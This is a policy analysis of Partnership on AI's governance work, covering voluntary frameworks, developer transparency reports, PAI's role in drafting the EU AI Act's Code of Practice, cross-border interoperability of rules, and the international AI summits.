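PAI's case for voluntary frameworks is roughly that AI changes faster than legislatures can act, and a law written too early may require the wrong things. On this view, until lawmakers are ready, companies can follow a published set of practices and outsiders can judge them against it. Lawmakers can then build on something tested. This fits PAI's statement that its guidance is meant to complement regulation.

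*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 PAI report by Tanjaya and Pratt, recommends that companies, civil society and researchers first agree on norms for documenting what models do after release. Standards bodies might then turn those norms into technical standards, and policymakers should "explore" where guidance and rules are needed.

Critics reply that the last step, legislation, may never come. Voluntary practice can delay a law, because legislators may wait to see whether companies keep their promises. It can also weaken the law, because legislators may start from what companies have already agreed to do. In *NTIA Request for Comment*, its submission to the 2023 NTIA inquiry, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington research group, wrote that accountability practices would have "no meaningful impact" without clear legal standards and enforceable remedies. Data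 & Society, whose director sits on PAI's steering committee, thought documentation and impact assessments should be mandatory. In *Response to the NTIA's Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, Oduro, Singh and Metcalf (2023) argued that people cannot protect themselves from AI systems without a statutory right to inspect them and demand changes.

Business groups like the voluntary approach for its own sake. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) told NTIA that AI governance should be flexible and come from a "voluntary, risk-based, and multi-stakeholder process". Much of that phrase could have come from PAI, but PAI says it expects law to follow, and a lobbyist who quotes PAI's frameworks can easily leave that out.

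PAI has itself made one of the better arguments against relying on voluntary practice. In its 2025 submission on research, it wrote that there is "insufficient economic incentive for industry to comprehensively assure AI technologies", because shareholders press companies to launch quickly and small firms lack the resources. Tanjaya and Pratt also listed misaligned incentives among the five main obstacles to documentation. If incentives are the problem, publishing better guidance will not be enough, and asking policymakers to explore the need for rules is a cautious response. PAI's argument would be easier to test if it set a level of adoption and a deadline, and said it would call for a legal duty if companies missed them.

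### What 13 developers disclose

PAI has at least begun to measure adoption. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (Pratt and Tanjaya, April 2026) reviewed how 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models after release. Pratt and Tanjaya read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, looking for four practices divided into 19 processes (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). They then rated the progress that "practice leaders" and the rest of the field made between 2025 and 2026.

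| Practice | Progress by leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Share information on how people use the models | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enable and share research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and disclose policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

(PAI's web summary rates the rest of the field "limited" on usage information in one table and "moderate" in another.)

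The leading companies' progress on reporting usage supports PAI's view. Some now publish what people use their models for, without compromising privacy, and are developing a format that others could copy or a government could require. But the public still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers have warned of risks to entry-level jobs, yet they have published no research on abuse of workers or on how they source labour. They report environmental effects in ways that make comparison difficult. Overall, companies tell the public more about how popular and useful their models are than about the damage they do, much as a critic of voluntary disclosure would predict.

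PAI singles out child sexual abuse material as the only kind of misuse that is reported. US law already requires online services to report such material when they become aware of it. According to the report, the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. This is only one case, but it suggests that a legal duty affects whether misuse is reported.

PAI also observed in the report that recent legislation, like many voluntary commitments, increasingly has companies disclose information to governments privately. A binding rule of that kind might help a regulator but leave the public no better informed, so supporters of regulation have reason to consider whether disclosure is public as well as whether it is mandatory.

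The ratings describe a year's progress, so a company that started from almost nothing could make significant progress and still disclose little. They cover what developers make public, which may be incomplete or flattering. PAI is also partly grading its own members, since seven of the 13 organisations (the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are on its 2025 partner list. The other six are Alibaba, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Mistral and Stability AI.

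An outside measure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), was less encouraging: developers' average score out of 100 dropped from 58 in 2024 to 40. Some of the fall may reflect new indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Still, the areas where companies were most opaque included the use and impact of models after release, which PAI had been trying to make more transparent. The two findings are compatible if a few companies are improving while most disclose little, but that would mean a voluntary benchmark has mainly reached the companies most willing to follow it.

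Finlay seems to accept that the evidence is thin. When Partnership on AI (2026) announced a Global AI Progress Hub in July 2026, she said, "The responsible AI field does not lack principles", and added, "What it lacks is proof". Organisations will use the hub to document their actions and progress, PAI will assess the field in an annual report, and the public will get access in spring 2027. Companies will again decide what to submit, so the hub's value as proof will depend on how much of that material PAI or others can check.

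## The EU AI Act, the UK summit and international governance

The EU AI Act is a binding law that bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for others that it classes as high-risk, and places duties on providers of general-purpose models. In *Statement from CEO Rebecca Finlay on the European Union’s AI Act*, Finlay called it "a historic and necessary first step" in showing how regulators can act across the public and private sectors.

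The statement is undated, but Finlay must have made it between October 2021, when she became chief executive, and early 2023. In it she promised a code on synthetic media "this year", and Partnership on AI celebrated the first anniversary of its Synthetic Media Framework in March 2024. She was therefore endorsing a draft of the Act, which the European Commission had written in 2021 and whose final terms were not yet settled. Negotiators reached a political deal on 8 December 2023, which Breton (2023) greeted with the word "Historic!" in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*. The law received final approval on 21 May 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *EU greenlights AI Act as tech giants commit to responsible model development* (2024).

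Finlay praised a ban on discriminatory algorithms in settings such as predictive policing and recruitment, and a duty to tell people when they encounter deepfakes. She overstated the ban, because the Act treats recruitment software as high-risk and lets companies sell it if they meet requirements on matters such as risk management and human oversight. Her comments are still her plainest support for binding rules, and are more specific than her later remarks about "appropriate regulation". She did not mention general-purpose models, for which the 2021 draft had no separate rules.

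Finlay also presented two voluntary PAI tools as a bridge between "emerging policy and responsible practice". The first, ABOUT ML, is a free library of guidance on documenting AI systems, which she recommended to anyone preparing for the Act's requirements on transparency, risk and accountability. The second was the planned synthetic media code, which became PAI's 2023 framework.

### How the Code of Practice works

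The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and, if a model is advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", to assess and reduce that risk. It leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice. Thirteen scientists led the drafting over eleven months, with comments from more than 1,000 participants, according to *From Code to Compliance*, a brief from the European think tank interface (Soder and Prović, 2025). The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and the Act's requirements for these providers took effect on 2 August.

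A provider that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. A provider that does not sign must prove compliance some other way, and Soder and Prović expected regulators to scrutinise non-signatories more closely. The Act binds both, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Companies therefore cannot opt out of complying, which addresses the main objection critics raise against voluntary frameworks in the US.

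Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers, though many open models are exempt from the transparency chapter. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and Apple, both PAI partners, are not on the list.

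PAI took part in drafting the EU AI Act's Code of Practice from the start, in September 2024. It reported in *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* (31 July 2025) that it had joined plenary sessions, contributed to all four working groups and sent written feedback on several drafts. Its submissions dealt with transparency and safety.

In November 2024, soon after the first draft of the Code appeared, Partnership on AI drew on its own Model Deployment Guidance to advise the drafters to expect revisions, tailor the text to the type of model and release, and cover the companies that adapt, host and build on models as well as those that train them. The final Code follows this advice only in part. The Commission can update it, and its commitments are more demanding for providers with more advanced models. But it covers only model providers, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models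 fall on them.

PAI's guidance recommends that providers do more when they make their models more widely available, whereas the EU rules exempt providers from the transparency chapter if they release a model under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses systemic risk. This exemption spares small open developers some paperwork, but people who build on their models may get less information.

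### Did the Code reflect PAI's advice?

PAI wrote in July 2025 that the final Code reflected most of its recommendations. PAI did not list them in that post, so the best available way to check the claim is to compare the four features it welcomed with what the Code and the Act require.

The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, which PAI welcomed because regulators and customers can compare models more easily when every provider answers the same questions. The Act already required documentation, but the form was new. Incident reporting is weaker evidence that anyone influenced the drafters, since the Act itself obliges providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents. The Code also provides for external evaluation (tests by people outside the company), but Soder and Prović noted that it does so only in specific circumstances.

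PAI was also pleased that the drafters had widened the list of systemic risks to include risks to fundamental rights, but the Code's treatment of these risks is weaker than PAI's summary suggests. The safety chapter requires its signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must consider fundamental rights as part of a broader set of concerns when they look for further risks, which leaves much to their judgement.

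CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of PAI's partner CDT, had pressed the drafters much harder on this point. It objected that the first draft put speculative dangers such as loss of control ahead of harms already happening, an order it called "backwards". It wanted the list to include invasions of privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. It also wanted a broader definition of discrimination, because the draft counted only discrimination that was both "large-scale" and illegal. The final Code meets these demands only in part, at best.

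The Center for Data Innovation, another PAI partner but closer to industry's view, had also asked the EU to separate actual from speculative risks. But in *Comments to the European AI Office on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI Models*, Bhatti wanted the Code to prioritize innovation and adoption, whereas CDT Europe wanted providers to put more effort into people's rights. PAI acknowledged that "views differ about the precise terms of the final Code" and praised the drafters for responding to feedback. It did not mention that they had dropped the whistleblower provisions found in earlier drafts. The final text only refers to an existing EU directive, and Soder and Prović say this directive probably would not protect employees in the United States.

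PAI did ask for fuller guidance on what companies should tell the public. The Code only encourages companies to consider this, though it requires them to give information to regulators and to businesses that build on their models. PAI also asked for "safe harbor" provisions to protect outside evaluators from legal action when they probe a model for weaknesses, and for a better measure of which models pose systemic risk than the computing power used to train them.

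### Europe after the Code

In June 2025 the Commission was planning an "Apply AI" strategy to get more businesses and public bodies to use AI. In a short reply to the consultation, Partnership on AI (2025) said the strategy should assess the effects on jobs, including those of the workers who label and clean training data. It also said that faster adoption must not increase risks such as bias, misinformation and harm to fundamental rights, and that the EU should address these risks through the Code, public procurement and any review of its privacy and online-platform laws. PAI based both points on the argument about trust and adoption that it also made in Washington that month. CCIA Europe's *Making the Apply AI Strategy work* (2025), the technology industry's reply to the same consultation, backed the EU's drive for "simplification and enhanced competitiveness".

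In November 2025 the Commission extended simplification to the AI Act, proposing to delay the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, as Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported. The campaign group Finance Watch objected that a biased model might deny someone a loan without their knowledge. The European Parliament adopted the changes in June 2026, according to The Good Lobby, an advocacy group. PAI does not appear to have taken a public position on the delay, although the high-risk rules include the recruitment rules that Finlay had specifically praised.

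PAI had by then set up a European Steering Committee, its first regional body, to advise on its strategy in the EU and UK and on how companies put the Code into practice. PAI said 25 of its 140 partners are headquartered there. The committee's 18 members include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon, none of which has a seat on the main Policy Steering Committee. Staff of the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, are also members. One member, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, hoped the committee would help put in place safeguards like those in aviation and medicine. Another, Peter Van Dyck, a partner at the law firm A&O Shearman, valued "a seat at the table where global AI norms are shaped", which he called critical for advising clients.

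### The case for interoperability

PAI's work in different countries is based on an argument for interoperability, which means making rules compatible enough that one set of documents or tests can serve several countries. Howell and Ifayemi (2024) made the argument at length for PAI that October in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*. They described a spectrum that runs from two countries having identical rules to two countries having rules that nobody can obey at the same time. They thought problems were most likely in between, where a company can comply with both sets of rules but must do the work twice, and outsiders get records they cannot easily compare.

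Howell and Ifayemi compared the documentation requirements of eight frameworks, including the three below. The G7, a group of wealthy democracies, drew up the Hiroshima Code of Conduct for developers of advanced AI to follow voluntarily. The thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model.

| | EU AI Act | Hiroshima Code of Conduct | US executive order (revoked January 2025) |
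|---|---|---|---|
| Binding on developers | Yes | No | In part |
| Training data | Publish a summary | Document it, but no duty to publish | No general rule |
| Serious incidents | Record and report to regulators | Keep records | No rule |
| Models with extra duties | Above 10²⁵ operations | "The most advanced", with no number | Above 10²⁶ operations |

Howell and Ifayemi urged the G7 to develop its Hiroshima Code in step with the EU's code, perhaps until a company that followed the Hiroshima Code would also satisfy the EU. In 2024, a company that sold a model in the EU and followed the Hiroshima Code could write one technical file for both, because neither text gave much detail about what the file should contain. If the EU and the G7 filled in the details separately, the company would need two files, and a researcher comparing its model with a rival's might find that the two companies had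 answered different questions.

Thresholds come before documents because they determine who has to write the documents. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have had extra duties in the EU but none under the US order. Matching the numbers would not have solved the problem, because the two texts covered different dangers. The US order was about threats to security, the economy and public health, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, while the EU definition also covers fundamental rights and society as a whole. Howell and Ifayemi wanted governments to agree first on which capabilities call for extra rules.

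Compatible rules would save companies money, and Howell and Ifayemi argued that small firms would benefit most. They also expected the public to benefit, because auditors could compare models across borders and companies would have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. They warned repeatedly against a "lowest common denominator" and wrote that countries should agree on good practice before they align their rules.

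That warning has become more important since the US revoked its order, which left the EU with the only numerical threshold among the eight frameworks. PAI nevertheless asked the EU in July 2025 to bring its threshold as close as possible to those for frontier models elsewhere, within the limits of the Act. When one jurisdiction has binding rules and most others have voluntary ones, the easiest way to align them is to loosen the binding ones. PAI clearly does not want that, but it has not said which parts of the EU rules it would keep if other countries refused to match them.

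Some differences between governments may be worth accepting. Soder and Prović argued that governments already agree on much of what developers should do and differ mainly on how to make them do it, so they can learn from each other's methods. They too favoured shared standards and mutual recognition of tests. International agreement would also not stop a fixed threshold from covering more models as computing gets cheaper. The Code's drafters meant the safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers at a time, but by July 2025 about 33 models had passed 10²⁵ operations. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because one provider can have several models.

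### London, the UN and the safety institutes

PAI released its Model Deployment Guidance at a policy forum in London, McKay reported in *Partnership on AI Releases Initial Guidance for Safe AI Model Deployment*. Three days later, PAI published a post about the forum, *The Time Is Now to Act Together on AI Governance*. The UK opened its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park the following week, so governments had a detailed text available just before they met.

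PAI's listed policy posts from June 2023 to July 2024 include several responses to US agencies but none to a UK consultation. In those years the UK left AI to existing regulators, such as those for finance and medicine, and had no special rules for foundation models. The Labour government elected in 2024 said it would legislate for the most powerful models, but had delayed the bill by mid-2025. Howell and Ifayemi described the plans without taking a position on what the law should require, but they recommended that governments give their AI safety institutes enough money and authority.

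The United Nations was meanwhile considering its own role. In March 2024, PAI responded to *Governing AI for Humanity*, the interim report of a UN advisory body. At a forum in July, described in its *Towards Global Alignment and Interoperability*, PAI asked how a proposed UN scientific panel on AI would work alongside the safety institutes and the scientific report that the summits had commissioned. Howell and Ifayemi answered that October that each body needed a clear and separate job, because rival scientific bodies could lead countries towards different rules. They noted that most of the frameworks they had studied came from a few countries, mainly in the Global North. They wanted civil society and poorer countries to have more say, but did not propose a world regulator.

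### From Paris to Delhi

Howell and Ifayemi had hoped that the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, would settle how governments should follow up the scientific report. Instead, the US and UK refused to sign the summit's declaration. Metacast's *PAI at Paris* listed the refusal as part of the background to an interview with Finlay. PAI used the summit to start its project on AI assurance.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India’s AI Impact Summit* compares AI assurance to the safeguards behind a new house, which buyers trust because of building codes, licensed contractors and graded materials. AI has few equivalents. PAI found no settled accreditation or professional path for people who check AI systems, too little demand for independent checks, and little reason for developers to give outsiders access. It added that assurers in poorer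 countries also lack money and skilled staff and must test systems in many languages.

*Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* discloses that the project is a joint one between Partnership on AI and Resaro, a company that sells AI assurance. *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* names 21 members of its working group, including people from Microsoft, CDT and Mozilla, from other firms that sell audits or governance tools, and from two UK public bodies, the science and technology department and the AI Security Institute. The firms that sell these services know the practical obstacles well, but they would also profit if governments took PAI's advice to promote external assurance.

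Partnership on AI made twelve recommendations to policymakers in its first report from the project, released in Delhi in February 2026. They include giving external assurers better access to models and documents, finding ways to show that the assurers deserve trust, and using public procurement to support the field. None plainly calls for a law requiring developers to submit to an independent audit. PAI found that developers have little reason to open their models to outsiders, so some will probably do so only when a law or a large customer requires it.

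The Delhi summit was the first in the series held in the Global South. It also moved the agenda from safety towards spreading the use of AI, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The paper interprets US support for the final declaration as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation. Finlay welcomed two of the summit's commitments, on sharing data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages. She said of the data-sharing commitment, "We directly called for Frontier AI companies to share usage data," according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026). PAI had made that recommendation in 2025, but this does not show that it led to the summit's commitment.

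PAI also told the organisers that civil society needed a place in negotiating and drafting the outcomes, not only on discussion panels. A week after the summit, PAI promised in *Building Momentum* to host regular calls to prepare advice for the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and to use the UN Global Dialogue on AI, due in 2026, to review progress. It also promised to track whether governments and companies keep the commitments they have made at every summit since Bletchley. Such a record would be valuable because nobody can enforce those commitments, but PAI would have to report openly on companies that help fund its work.
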